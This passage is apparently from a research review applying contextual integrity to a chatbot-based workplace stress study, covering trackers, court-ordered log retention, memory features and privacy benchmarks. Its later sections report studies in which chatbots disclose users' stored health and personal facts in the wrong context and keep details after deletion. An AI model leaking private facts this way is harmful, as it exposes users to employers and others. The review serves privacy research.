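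There are also conditions that no computer can check. Only a human expert can decide whether the file was really transferred for the study, and nobody can know on the day of the transfer whether the university will delete it when it promised to. Datta and colleagues therefore let each statement be true, false or unknown. Their audit program checks what it can against the records and returns a shorter rule containing only the undecided parts. An ethics board could use the same idea without the software by asking the research team which conditions it can prove from its records and which ones someone must vouch for.

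Inference fits awkwardly because Nissenbaum and her co-authors included rules for computing one attribute of a person from others, but the norms in their model govern only transmissions. If another company's model sends the team a stress estimate, the norms can be applied to that transmission. If the team ran the same model on its own computer, it would learn the same thing about the participant without a transmission. The inference row should stay in the table in both cases.

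The formula tests a flow against whatever rules somebody has supplied, and its largest omission is that it doesn't test whether those rules are any good. DeYoung and colleagues warn in a footnote that a "norm" in their sense need not capture an appropriate social norm. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that the 2006 model assumes explicit norms, well-known contexts and participants with definite roles, which social networks lack. The same problem arises with chatbots, because a person complaining about work might be treating the program as a colleague, a counsellor or a diary. Programmers who need rules can take them from statutes, as *GoldCoin* (2024) does because social expectations are "challenging to define and subjective", but they are then testing whether a flow is legal.

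The formula also has no term for a context's purpose, so it cannot support Nissenbaum's later steps. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) adds contextual purpose to its own formal version of the theory. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, reported progress on deriving norms from a context's purpose but found that more work was needed on how contexts form and get their purposes. In planning a study, the notation is most useful for making the team specify who must have consented to what, and when.

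### Flows that researchers leave out

A review that Huang and Waeiss presented at the 2026 symposium suggests that researchers often describe privacy risks too narrowly. They examined 52 proposals submitted to Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which asks researchers to consider the wider harms their projects could cause. Only 19 of the proposals explicitly discussed privacy. Huang and Waeiss used the theory's parameters to code 23 information flows, 17 of which crossed from one context into another through secondary use, later deployment or both. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary of the findings, the proposals often considered no privacy risk beyond the possibility that someone could be identified.

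Some of the 33 proposals that did not discuss privacy may have involved no personal data, so the omission was not necessarily careless. They also came from a single university. The figure of 17 out of 23 is more informative because it concerns flows that the researchers themselves described. In the stress study, a team thinking only about identification would work hard to remove names before the release. It might never ask whether people who talked about their jobs to help a stress study would accept a company using the cleaned data to build software for screening job applicants.

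Researchers leave other flows out of their proposals because they don't know these flows exist. Many chatbot websites contain trackers, code from advertising or analytics companies that reports what visitors do. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (October 2026) audited 42 chat platforms, 25 general-purpose and 17 built for education, health or legal help. They opened accounts, submitted set prompts, moved between conversations, and recorded everything the browser sent. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact words.

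Most of this seems to be an unintended result of how the sites are designed. A chatbot site usually gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises what the user asked. Trackers routinely collect page titles. On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but in the stress study it could be "Coping with a manager who shouts". The trackers often missed the title when the user sent her first message, because the site had not generated it yet, and collected it when she came back to the conversation. All nine platforms that Bekos and colleagues tested one action at a time sent titles when the user returned. On two of them, a Microsoft tool called Clarity had copied the prompt from the text box before the title existed.

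The companies running the trackers could often tell whose conversation it was. Thirteen of the general-purpose platforms sent out titles or prompts, and 11 of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker. On eight of those 11, the same company received both. The same was true of seven of the eight leaking specialist platforms, where some of the material was sensitive, such as a prompt about anxiety and poor sleep on a health platform. Replacing every name in the university's files with a code does not stop an advertising company from identifying a participant whose email address it already has from the provider's website.

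These numbers come from two weeks in May 2026. Bekos and colleagues worked from the eastern United States and used free accounts on the web. They accepted every cookie request, so they can't tell what happens to users who refuse. ChatGPT and Grok were among the 21 but removed the trackers before the audit appeared, and a legal chatbot, TheLawGPT, fixed its settings after a warning.

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a September 2026 study by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, covers some of what the audit left out. It examined the websites of nine services and the Android apps of the eight that had one, and found 44 outside organisations, with at least one advertising or tracking company in every service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed material from conversations, including titles, prompts, screenshots and web addresses. Some trackers started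 only after the user accepted optional cookies, so a participant's answer to a cookie banner changes who receives her data.

Several providers gave conversations permanent web addresses that anyone could open without logging in, so a tracker that received an address could read the entire exchange. A team filling in its table would probably have classed the address as technical data rather than as conversation content.

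The stress study therefore needs a seventh row, in which the provider's website sends titles, and perhaps messages and email addresses, to advertising companies, relying on a cookie banner for permission. These companies are outside recipients, meaning anyone other than the participant, the researchers and the provider. The team can look for them before recruiting anyone by opening test accounts, recording the browser's traffic and returning to an old conversation the next day. Hafferty and colleagues presented similar work in progress at the 2026 symposium, simulating students, teachers and administrators to trace what school monitoring software collects. If the test finds trackers, participants can use a browser that blocks them, or the team can build its own page that passes messages to the provider, though either way the provider would still receive everything participants write.

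People may read the logs too. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A research team can ask its provider who reads conversations and who those readers work for, even if no court has ruled on the claim.

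In a study of stress at work, the employer could be the most damaging outside recipient. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), drawing on reporting by the *Washington Post*, notes that business versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's services can let an administrator see employees' chats and files. A participant who complains about her manager on her work account may be writing where the manager's colleagues can read it. The team can easily prevent this by giving her a separate account and asking her not to use it on a work computer.

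### Court orders and the promise of confidentiality

Researchers commonly promise participants confidentiality. They can make that promise for the university's copy of a chat log, but the chatbot provider has its own copy, and a court can order the provider to keep it or hand it over.

This has happened to ChatGPT users who had no part in the dispute. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

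The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million of the logs, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, reportedly with so much blacked out that the court called it unusable. In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing that it had tools to search them, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

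OpenAI no longer has to save every new ChatGPT log, but a sample of users' conversations has gone to its opponents in a lawsuit about newspaper articles. Any one study participant was unlikely to be in that sample, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI was supposed to remove identifying details first. Removing those details protects people less when the conversation is a long account of one office and the people in it.

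A lawsuit involving the participant herself is a more serious risk. If she sues her employer for unfair dismissal, four weeks of messages about her manager are obvious evidence, and the employer's lawyers may ask for them. They may not need to approach the provider or the university. Tech Times UK reports that the *Washington Post* found a dozen recent proceedings over two years in which chatbot logs entered public court records, and that in many of them the transcripts came from users' own devices.

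Few participants are likely to have thought of this. The same article cites a DuckDuckGo survey of AI users in which 75% did not know, or were not sure, that law enforcement can subpoena conversations with chatbots. A participant who doesn't know this can't take it into account, and an assurance that "your conversations will remain confidential" would lead her to think that her messages can't be subpoenaed.

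The team should promise confidentiality only for its own copy of the conversations, and only within the limits of the law. It should tell participants that the company running the chatbot keeps a separate copy, and that a court could order the team, the company or the participant to produce the conversations. It should also explain that deleting a participant's log from the university's server when she withdraws does not delete the company's copy. Participants should know all this before they type their first message, because someone in a dispute with her employer may reasonably decide not to take part.

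## Deciding who receives what a person tells a chatbot

Contextual integrity requires an analyst to name the recipient of every flow. Most recipients in the stress study are easy to name because they are universities and companies, but the recipient of the conversation itself is harder. Suppose that on Tuesday night a participant types that she has started drinking before her Wednesday meeting so that nobody will see her hands shake. The chatbot replies within seconds, the provider stores the exchange, and the university team will receive it on Friday. By Wednesday morning she has told someone or something about her drinking, but quite possibly no person has read her message.

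People who trace information flows through other software have the same difficulty. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the simulations of school monitoring software presented at the 2026 symposium raised the question of how non-human systems fit the theory's parameters. For a chatbot, that question has at least four answers, and they lead to different consent forms.

| Answer | Who has the message on Wednesday morning | What the consent form must explain | Which norms apply |
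|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is a channel | Nobody, until the team gets it on Friday | How the team handles the logs | Those between researcher and participant |
| The provider is the recipient | The provider | Also the company's storage, training and staff access | Also those for companies that hold sensitive data |
| The chatbot is a new kind of recipient | The chatbot | What the system remembers, infers and passes on | Unsettled, perhaps borrowed from counselling or friendship |
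| There are two recipients | The chatbot and the provider | Both, and how they differ | Both sets, which may conflict |

The channel answer treats the chatbot like a telephone. When a woman calls her sister to talk about her drinking, the phone company carries the call but isn't a party to it. A chatbot, however, composes the other half of the conversation, and the services in Christakis's comparison kept conversations by default to improve their products, which a phone company doesn't normally do. A consent form based on the telephone model would leave out a company that already has the message.

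If the provider is the recipient, the chatbot is its equipment. This answer is practical because a company, unlike a chatbot, can sign a contract, delete a file or face a lawsuit. It describes accurately where the words go, but it doesn't explain why she wrote them. Few people would type that sentence into a web form addressed to a technology company, but she wrote it in a conversation with a chatbot that had been asking about her week.

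### Four ways an AI system changes a flow

The recipients in Nissenbaum's standard examples are doctors, employers, friends and companies, so adding a chatbot to the list needs an argument. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*. They write about AI agents, meaning products that carry out tasks, interact with users and can act in the world, even if only by talking. They identify four ways AI systems may alter information flows.

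1. The system may collect new types of information. Register and colleagues imagine a doctor who can read minds. Patients expect to choose what they tell a doctor, and this one would learn things they had not chosen to tell. In the stress study, a system might guess at the drinking from the hour and the spelling of the messages before the participant mentioned it.
2. It may bring in third parties. The provider learns about a drinking problem that the participant might otherwise have taken to a counsellor.
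3. The system may itself be a new kind of receiver, with unfamiliar abilities or an unfamiliar role. A patient may confide in a psychotherapist partly because the therapist can empathise. If an AI therapist can't, the patient is confiding in a different sort of listener from the one that the norms of therapy assume.
4. It may follow new transmission rules. A human therapist keeps confidences but may break them if a client seriously endangers herself or others. An AI therapist might raise the alarm too often or too rarely, and its patients may be unable to tell which.

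Register and colleagues treat each change as a possible breach, which the later steps of Nissenbaum's framework must still evaluate. Only the third change requires counting the chatbot as a recipient. An analyst who lists only the provider can still record new information types, other companies and altered rules. The case for treating the chatbot as a new kind of recipient therefore depends on whether people care what kind of listener they are talking to, and in therapy they plainly can.

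### Weak and strong access

Register and colleagues also draw on theories of privacy as limited access, such as Gavison's. They distinguish weak access, the acquisition of personal information, from strong access, which requires another subject to perceive or understand that information. A camera recording a street gains weak access, while a guard who watches the recording gains strong access. An AI system enables indirect strong access when a person later reads the information it gathers. If the system itself can understand the information, it has direct strong access.

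In the stress study, the provider's system has weak access to the message on Tuesday night, and a researcher who opens the log on Friday has strong access. Register and colleagues describe two accounts of what strong access requires, and whether anyone has it between those times depends on which account is used.

The first proposed condition is semantic understanding, the ability to grasp what information means. In its favour, interpreting someone seems to require only understanding information about her, and people care about how others interpret them. The second is phenomenal consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience. Its supporters argue that an observer's understanding can be good or bad for the person observed only if the observer has experiences. Register and colleagues find it plausible that at least one of the two conditions is sufficient. They think AI agents may meet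 the first relatively soon, and that meeting the second is less likely but not impossible.

If chatbots have neither capacity, they might protect privacy in one respect. Unlike a human therapist, an AI therapist could offer what Register and colleagues call "accessless" care, in which a patient gets help without anyone learning her secret, provided nobody else could get at the records.

Register and colleagues first write that weak and strong access both diminish privacy, but later write that strong access reduces it while weak access brings only hypothetical risks. The later statement is close to the position of philosophers who deny that people lose any privacy when a machine reads what they write.

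### Whether a machine's reading counts

Macnish (2018) explains in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* that the extent of a privacy invasion depends on how privacy is defined. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting vast quantities of internet data. If privacy is control over one's information, the agencies had invaded it on a huge scale, but the invasion was much smaller if privacy is a matter of access. According to Register and colleagues, Macnish later argued that a camera acquiring information does not in itself count as access.

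Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, defend a similar view. They distinguish an interest in security, which is damaged when someone uses information to harm a person, from an interest in "privacy per se", which concerns how other people perceive her. People usually know more about themselves than others do, so they can shape those perceptions by choosing what to reveal. A person watched by her neighbour's cat can still do this, because the cat attaches no meaning to what it sees. Elliott and Soifer hold that AI systems resemble the cat more than its owner. On their account, an algorithm that uses a person's data to refuse her a loan damages her security but not her privacy.

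Elliott and Soifer published this in April 2022 and had in mind systems that collect data in the background and build profiles the subject rarely sees. A chatbot is harder to compare with a cat, because it can summarise the participant's week, connect the drinking with the meeting and suggest that she is afraid of her manager. The chatbot is more like the owner if understanding means interpreting information correctly and using it, but it may still be more like the cat if understanding means that the words matter to someone. Elliott and Soifer do not settle this, since they describe the crucial capacity both as "semantic understanding" and as meaning that includes the observer's reaction.

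Elliott and Soifer also stress what they call a feedback loop, in which people learn who they are from how others respond to them. Someone whose jokes get no laughs, for example, may conclude that she isn't witty. They find little of this in automated profiling. People do try to improve their credit ratings, but a credit rating concerns a small part of anyone's identity. This part of their argument doesn't carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot replies to every message. A participant can present herself as a conscientious worker with an unreasonable boss, see whether the reply supports that picture, and change her story or her opinion of herself. The feedback may be poor, because replies that support every self-description teach her little about how people see her, but the loop still exists.

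In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, Müller (2009) responds to American lawyers and officials who defended the mass screening of communications by saying that only computers did the reading. He argues that a machine breaches privacy if it understands what it analyses, and that otherwise a human must complete the analysis and breaches privacy in doing so.

The second half of this argument holds when somebody needs the result, as an investigator looking for suspects does. It also applies to the Friday transfer, because the researchers will read the logs or the stress scores. It fails for the Tuesday conversation, where the only result anyone needed was the reply. If the provider deleted that exchange the next day, no person would have completed anything.

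Mooradian (2024), in *Conversational Agents and Personal Privacy Harms Case Study*, tests the opposite assumption, that only the company behind the system matters. He imagines a personal adviser called iSoph that runs on its own computer and observes its user through cameras and her browsing. It sends nothing to its developer or anyone else, and the user is certain of this. In a human-sounding voice, it tells her how many hours she has spent on social media and recommends articles to balance her politics. Mooradian suggests that after enough remarks like this, she may feel constantly watched and even judged, and may stop doing things she would otherwise have done at home.

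The case is fictional, and iSoph's cameras and unprompted comments make it more intrusive than a chatbot that waits for a message. iSoph's remarks also show her that it has learned something about her. This distinguishes it from a painting with staring eyes, which can make people uneasy but which nobody lists as a recipient. If a university ran the stress study's chatbot on its own servers, the provider would no longer appear in the table of flows, but a participant could still hold back because of how the program replied.

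For most purposes, an analyst can use contextual integrity without settling what machines understand. Suppose the provider sent the Tuesday message to the employer's payroll software, which cut the participant's bonus before any person had read it. Almost everyone would call this flow inappropriate without asking whether the software understood the message. Weak access is enough for a prima facie violation, because the norms concern who may have the information and on what terms. The dispute about strong access bears on the narrower question of whether the chatbot's reply means that someone has formed a view of the participant.

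### How the listener affects what people say

People can treat a chatbot as a listener even if philosophers deny that it is one. In Register and colleagues' account, fluent conversation can lead people to attribute feelings or a mind to the system. As they keep using it, they may develop rapport, a sense of trust and familiarity, and habits of reciprocity, in which one disclosure invites another. Companies have a commercial reason to encourage these feelings, which keep people using the product. Some designs also manipulate users into revealing things, for instance by exaggerating what the system needs to know. Users also tire of managing their privacy. When there are too many settings and they don't know who will receive their information, they may stop trying and say more.

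Discomfort leads people to disclose less to machines. Some people find human-like machines uncanny, a reaction that may weaken as the machines improve or become familiar. Others hold back out of fear, frustration or worry about their data, which may not fade with time. Register and colleagues call their predictions tentative, and experiments have found both more and less disclosure to machines.

In a four-week study, these habits could make the last logs much more revealing than the first. The participant consented before any rapport developed, when she may have expected to write about deadlines. Halfway through, the team could remind her who receives her messages and ask whether she wants to continue.

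### Interviews with disabled users

A recent interview study shows who people think is listening when they talk to a chatbot. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, September 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The participants used an assistant at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting back. They included people who were blind, deaf or chronically ill and people with mobility or mental health disabilities, and most had more than one disability. A disabled researcher interviewed each participant over Zoom for about an hour. Two researchers then coded all the transcripts, using the theory's parameters to organise the codes.

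Six participants felt freer or found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. They thought of the assistant as a discreet helper that needed the facts and wouldn't judge them. One, who is blind or has low vision, would rather tell an AI system than a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled after learning about the disability. All six knew that a company was involved, and two worried about it, but none said the worry affected what they said about disability.

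Three others thought first of the company that stores the messages and told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted. One of them, who has a sighted spouse and pays for a visual interpreter, pointed out that many blind people can't be so careful.

The remaining three participants fit neither group. One wrote a disability into the assistant's instructions and later wondered whether the company had looked at those conversations before rejecting an internship application. Another told people and the assistant only what they needed to know. The third, who has multiple sclerosis and a related anxiety disorder, felt judged by the system itself, as Mooradian's invented user did. When this participant asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit their needs, it in effect told them to get better at taking criticism. So they now use it without an account, to prevent it from building up a picture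 of them and giving "an evaluation of who I am".

Taheri and colleagues conclude that the six and the three held the same norms but applied them to different recipients. The rules for the assistant were detailed, covering what to disclose for each task and in what words. The rules for the company were the general ones people apply to institutions, such as limits on purpose and storage. Taheri and colleagues see the same division in a survey where disabled people's liking for AI readers of sensitive documents depended on whether a technology company would get the images.

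The researchers divided the participants into groups based on their interpretation of the interviews, and twelve people, most of them experienced with technology, can't show how common each attitude is. Two of the three who focused on the company were also among the lightest users, so experience may explain part of the difference. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that both attitudes exist among people using the same products, so two participants in the stress study could sign the same form with different recipients in mind.

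Memory features carry information from one conversation into later ones, which makes the assistant a more consequential recipient. Seven of the twelve liked not having to explain themselves again. But when one participant who had discussed a diet with an assistant asked it where to have dinner with a friend, it replied that the restaurant didn't fit the diet. In the stress study, if a participant used her everyday account, the chatbot could mention an old diagnosis in a conversation about deadlines, and the team would receive that conversation on Friday. New accounts prevent this only if participants use them for nothing else.

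### What the word "agent" hides

The 2026 symposium opened in June with a panel on AI agents. Nissenbaum, Shvartzshnaider and the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe took questions, then other participants joined the discussion. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise it without attributing remarks to individuals. A recurring theme was that the word "agent" brings in social and philosophical assumptions that can obscure who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data goes. Users who think of a system as their agent may overestimate its independence and their control over it, and overlook the commercial incentives and conflicts of interest of the company in charge.

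The same thing can happen in a consent form that says "The assistant will get to know you and ask about your day", which mentions the chatbot and leaves out everyone else involved. In the stress study, the participant wants relief, the team wants data and the provider wants her to keep using its product. A follow-up question about her manager may serve all three, but she should know that the provider decides how the chatbot behaves when their interests conflict. The form could say "a program run by this company will ask you questions, and the company will keep your answers".

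The panel's point weakens the third answer, that the chatbot is simply a new kind of recipient, because a form that described only the chatbot would leave out the parties most able to use the information. The point does not refute the fourth answer, which includes the provider.

### When the sender is unclear

It can be as unclear who sends information to a chatbot as who receives it. In work in progress presented at the symposium, Dudas and colleagues examined how young people use ChatGPT through personal and shared accounts, with examples from Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia. Some shared an account because they couldn't afford their own. Dudas and colleagues call such decisions "impossible choices", because refusing to share would mean going without the tool.

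If a participant in the stress study shares her account with her brother, the provider may send the team his messages along with hers. He has not consented, and the team may not notice that some of the messages are his. A message like "I haven't slept since the review" could be from either of them, so the second model might add his insomnia to her stress score. The brother can also read about her drinking in the shared account, so he is a recipient too, and no contract with the provider covers him.

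An account with one user can cause similar confusion. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants used an assistant to do research for clients, and it began to attribute the clients' details to the participant, including jobs at organisations where that person had never worked. Taheri and colleagues tentatively propose that assistants support separate people under one account. Until assistants do, a research team can pay for separate accounts and ask participants to sign out on shared devices. Excluding anyone who shares an account would be simpler, but it would tend to remove poorer people from the study.

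### A rule for naming recipients

A workable rule is for the research team to keep two lists. The first covers every person and organisation that can store, read or act on a message. In the stress study, these are the provider, the university team, the company that runs the second model and anyone who shares the account. The second covers whomever participants think they are addressing, which the team can learn by asking a few people in a pilot. The chatbot belongs on the second list. The team then checks the flow of information against the norms for each party on the first list and against what people would expect of the listener on the second. It has to disclose any of those expectations it can't meet.

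Part of the consent form might read:

> You will be writing to a computer program, though it may sound like a person. Nobody on our team will read your messages until Friday. The company that runs the program keeps a copy of your messages, and its staff may read some of them. Do not rely on the program to tell anyone if you are in danger.

Taheri and colleagues recommend showing people, right where they type, who can see a conversation, how long the company keeps it and whether the company trains on it. A team that builds its own chat page can add this notice itself.

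The rule leaves the chatbot off the list of actual recipients, which is a mistake if semantic understanding is enough for strong access and chatbots have it. When a commercial provider runs the system, adding the chatbot to the list would change the consent form very little, because the form already has to cover what the system remembers and passes on. The addition would matter more for a system like iSoph, where the list of actual recipients would otherwise be almost empty.

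The second list depends on beliefs that differ between participants and may shift over four weeks. The chatbot's design also shapes these beliefs. At the symposium, Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for the way organisations manipulate expectations to make a questionable flow look acceptable. If a provider designs its chatbot to seem like a confidant, the team can't treat the resulting frankness as proof that participants accept everything the provider does with their words.

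The first list may be incomplete, since the team can miss advertising trackers and a court can add a recipient later. An honest notice may also change the results. Participants who keep the company in mind may write less about drinking, as the three cautious interviewees would, and the team would then underestimate how stressed people are. The team can report that limitation, or run the program on its own servers so that there is no outside company to mention.

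## Deciding which context and norms apply

Once a research team knows who receives a message, it has to work out which norms those recipients should follow. Nissenbaum's procedure derives these norms from the context. The context is easy to identify for a fitness tracker that reports to a doctor. It is harder to identify for a general-purpose chatbot, which may act as tutor, confidant, clerk and search engine in a single evening with no change on the screen.

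Suppose a participant in the stress study types, "I had a panic attack in the stockroom today and told my manager it was food poisoning." If she had said this to her doctor, her union representative or her sister, different norms would govern what each of them could do with the information.

### Three candidate answers

The chatbot's role is a better guide to the context than the topic of the message. If the topic decided the context, a message about a panic attack would fall under the norms of health care, and the provider should use it only to help the participant and keep it from her employer and from advertisers. But a patient who tells a friend her diagnosis does not turn the friend into a doctor. The chatbot's role depends on what the participant requests. It is doing something like a nurse's job if she asks how to stop the next attack, and a clerk's job if she asks for an email explaining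 why she left early. However, she may make her request only after the provider has stored the sentence about the attack.

The second answer is that she is a company's customer. Customers expect a company to use what they tell it to provide the service and fix faults, so an engineer could read her message after a crash. This answer correctly describes where her words go. But private clinics and pharmacies have customers too, and people still expect a pharmacist to keep their prescriptions confidential, so commerce can add norms without removing those of health care. Nissenbaum has also resisted equating a context with a technology platform or a business model, because a company could then write the norms by which others judge it.

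The third answer is that no settled norms exist yet for confiding in a machine. The interviews by Taheri and colleagues lend this some support, since users of the same assistants disagreed about whom they were addressing. But without an established norm, the analyst cannot identify a departure from it and must assess harms and purposes directly. Providers may like this answer because it means their practices violate no norm. It also overstates the uncertainty, since hardly anyone would accept the provider forwarding the sentence to her manager, whatever they think about training. Mussgnug has argued for carrying established norms over to AI.

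The role is the best place to start because it explains why she wrote the sentence. The third answer is most plausible for particular flows, such as training, that have no close counterpart in a clinic or a friendship.

### What changes when the conversation is part of a study

Research is also a context, with its own roles and purpose. The participant has agreed to let the team read her logs in confidence for this study, so the Friday transfer has much clearer norms than the Tuesday message. The agreement does not change the terms between her and the provider, and the panic attack is still health information. If the team passed the sentence on to an employer that had paid for the study, it would break the norms of both research and medicine.

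The study may also be the reason she typed the sentence at all. A researcher who analyses old logs can say that the users had already told the provider everything in them, but the stress team asked her to talk to the chatbot about work. It therefore shares responsibility for the first flow and should choose a provider and settings that suit what people are likely to disclose.

### A therapist's manner without a therapist's duties

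The chatbot may answer the participant much as a counsellor would, asking when the attacks began and how she is sleeping. Some products ask for medical details outright. LLMBase's *Meta Muse Spark Health Data Requests Raise Privacy and Safety Concerns* (2026), a summary of testing by *Wired*, reports that Meta's model invited users to paste numbers from a glucose monitor or lab report, although the service did not comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so a company outside that group can ask the questions a doctor would ask without having the same legal duties.

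It is disputable whether imitating a role creates the duties of that role. The usual argument for medical confidentiality also applies to chatbots, since a person who fears exposure may lie to a chatbot or avoid it. But much of a therapist's duty depends on the therapist, who can lose her licence and can judge when to break a confidence.

It helps to separate the parts of the norm. A provider can withhold the message from employers and advertisers even if nobody involved has a licence, so that part carries over easily. The duty to act in an emergency, however, requires a competent person. A research team can instruct its chatbot not to offer counselling, or it can appoint a clinician and tell participants when that clinician reads the logs. If it does neither, participants may expect care that nobody is providing.

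### Conversations that do not mark a change of setting

A doctor who hears about someone's symptoms at a party can say, "Come and see me at the surgery", and both know that different rules will apply there. In a chat window, there is no such change of place to signal which rules apply. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, connect this problem to context collapse, in which audiences with different norms merge and a speaker can no longer adapt to each. Their example is the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael, who spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television carried his speeches to both.

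Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that something similar happens with a chatbot, even though it usually has one user and no crowd forms. The chatbot processes a conversation as one long string of text and may carry material from one part into another. A customer who reports a software bug and then asks about a bill may get troubleshooting steps in response to the billing question.

They are mainly concerned with whether conversations make sense, but the same mechanism can carry personal information from one task into another. Ten minutes after mentioning the panic attack, the participant might ask for help with her annual self-assessment and get a draft in which she met her targets "despite recent health difficulties". If she sends it without noticing the phrase, her manager learns what she had hidden with the story about food poisoning.

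Forgetting everything would prevent this mixing of contexts, but Sterken and Kirkpatrick note that a chatbot that remembers too little can't follow the conversation. Giving the model more text reduces forgetting but makes mixing more likely. They suggest letting users ask which context the system is using, and having the system ask them when the cues conflict. A research team can also ask participants to start a new conversation for each subject, but this only works if the product doesn't carry facts between conversations.

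### What ChatGPT saves about its users

Many chatbots now carry facts between conversations, through memory features that save statements about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, who had requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total, from 1,058 conversations.

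Dash and colleagues looked for explicit requests to save information by searching the message before each ChatGPT memory entry for words such as "remember" and "store". They found such requests for only 84 entries, about 4%, so ChatGPT had created the rest without one. Under the GDPR's definitions, 28% of entries contained personal data and 7% contained specially protected data, most often about health. About a third of participants had health information saved. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Some of these users may have asked, but the findings suggest that the training does not always work.

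Of the entries, 52% described psychological information, usually a wish or goal. One recorded that a user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A nurse might find that useful, but it could harm the user in a letter to a landlord. The entry keeps the subject and the type of information but omits the terms on which the user shared it. ChatGPT would need a record of those terms to follow them in a later conversation.

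Dash and colleagues describe 84% of memory entries as directly grounded in users' words. They measured this by shared wording and counted earlier memories as part of the history. An AI model they used to judge the entries rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system stored the memory "User likes Nirvana."

These figures describe a fairly small group, almost all from the United States and Europe and nearly three quarters male. The keyword search would miss requests that didn't use its keywords. The figure for personal data is rougher than the one for psychological content, because an AI model did the sorting and its results matched those of human checkers 74% of the time for personal data and 93% for psychological content.

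Users can view and delete ChatGPT's saved memories, but a research team should not rely on the settings page. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created two fictional users and had them talk with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. On average, the memory visible to users revealed about 20% less than the products had stored. All five still disclosed some personal details after the fictional users deleted everything. In a separate demonstration, Gemini leaked stored details in emails to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

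Jarin and colleagues gave their characters unusual details, so a chatbot that repeated one must have remembered it. The stress team can use the same method before recruiting. From a test account, it can tell the chatbot that the user has a rare allergy, delete the memory, and check whether the chatbot mentions the allergy in a new conversation.

### Whether models keep settings apart

Storing a fact does harm mainly when the system uses it in the wrong context. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using contextual integrity. The test used ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each, covering matters such as health, money and legal trouble. A model received all the facts about a person as memories and had to write messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan. For each task, some facts were necessary and others were inappropriate.

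The test produces two scores. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes. The model attempts every task five times, and the violation score is the share of facts that it reveals at least once where it should have withheld them. If the model has probability p of revealing a fact on one attempt, its probability of revealing that fact at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 5% risk per attempt becomes about 23% over five attempts.

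| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The scores measure the share of facts about a person that a model eventually reveals inappropriately, so Qwen's 69% does not mean that it leaked something in 69% of its messages. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task, 9.6% after forty, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. In one message about changed finances, a model gave a financial aid office the date the person's blood pressure medication had increased. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations, but it also left out necessary facts.

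The models in the table are now old, and later results are mixed. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that special training cut a small Qwen model's violations from about 26% to under 5%, but *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that tuning a model to be helpful can lead it to share stored facts where they don't belong. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to conversations between two AI agents and found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one. It used only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so its results may not apply to the commercial chatbot in the stress study.

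One remedy is to sort the memories by area of life before the model sees them. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They started with eleven headings, a choice they say Nissenbaum's 2004 article motivated, and let the sorting program add more. On another benchmark, sorting the memories reduced leakage between areas by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. It worked less well when a memory was ambiguous or belonged to several areas, such as a memory of a panic attack at work.

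### The objection that contexts are vague

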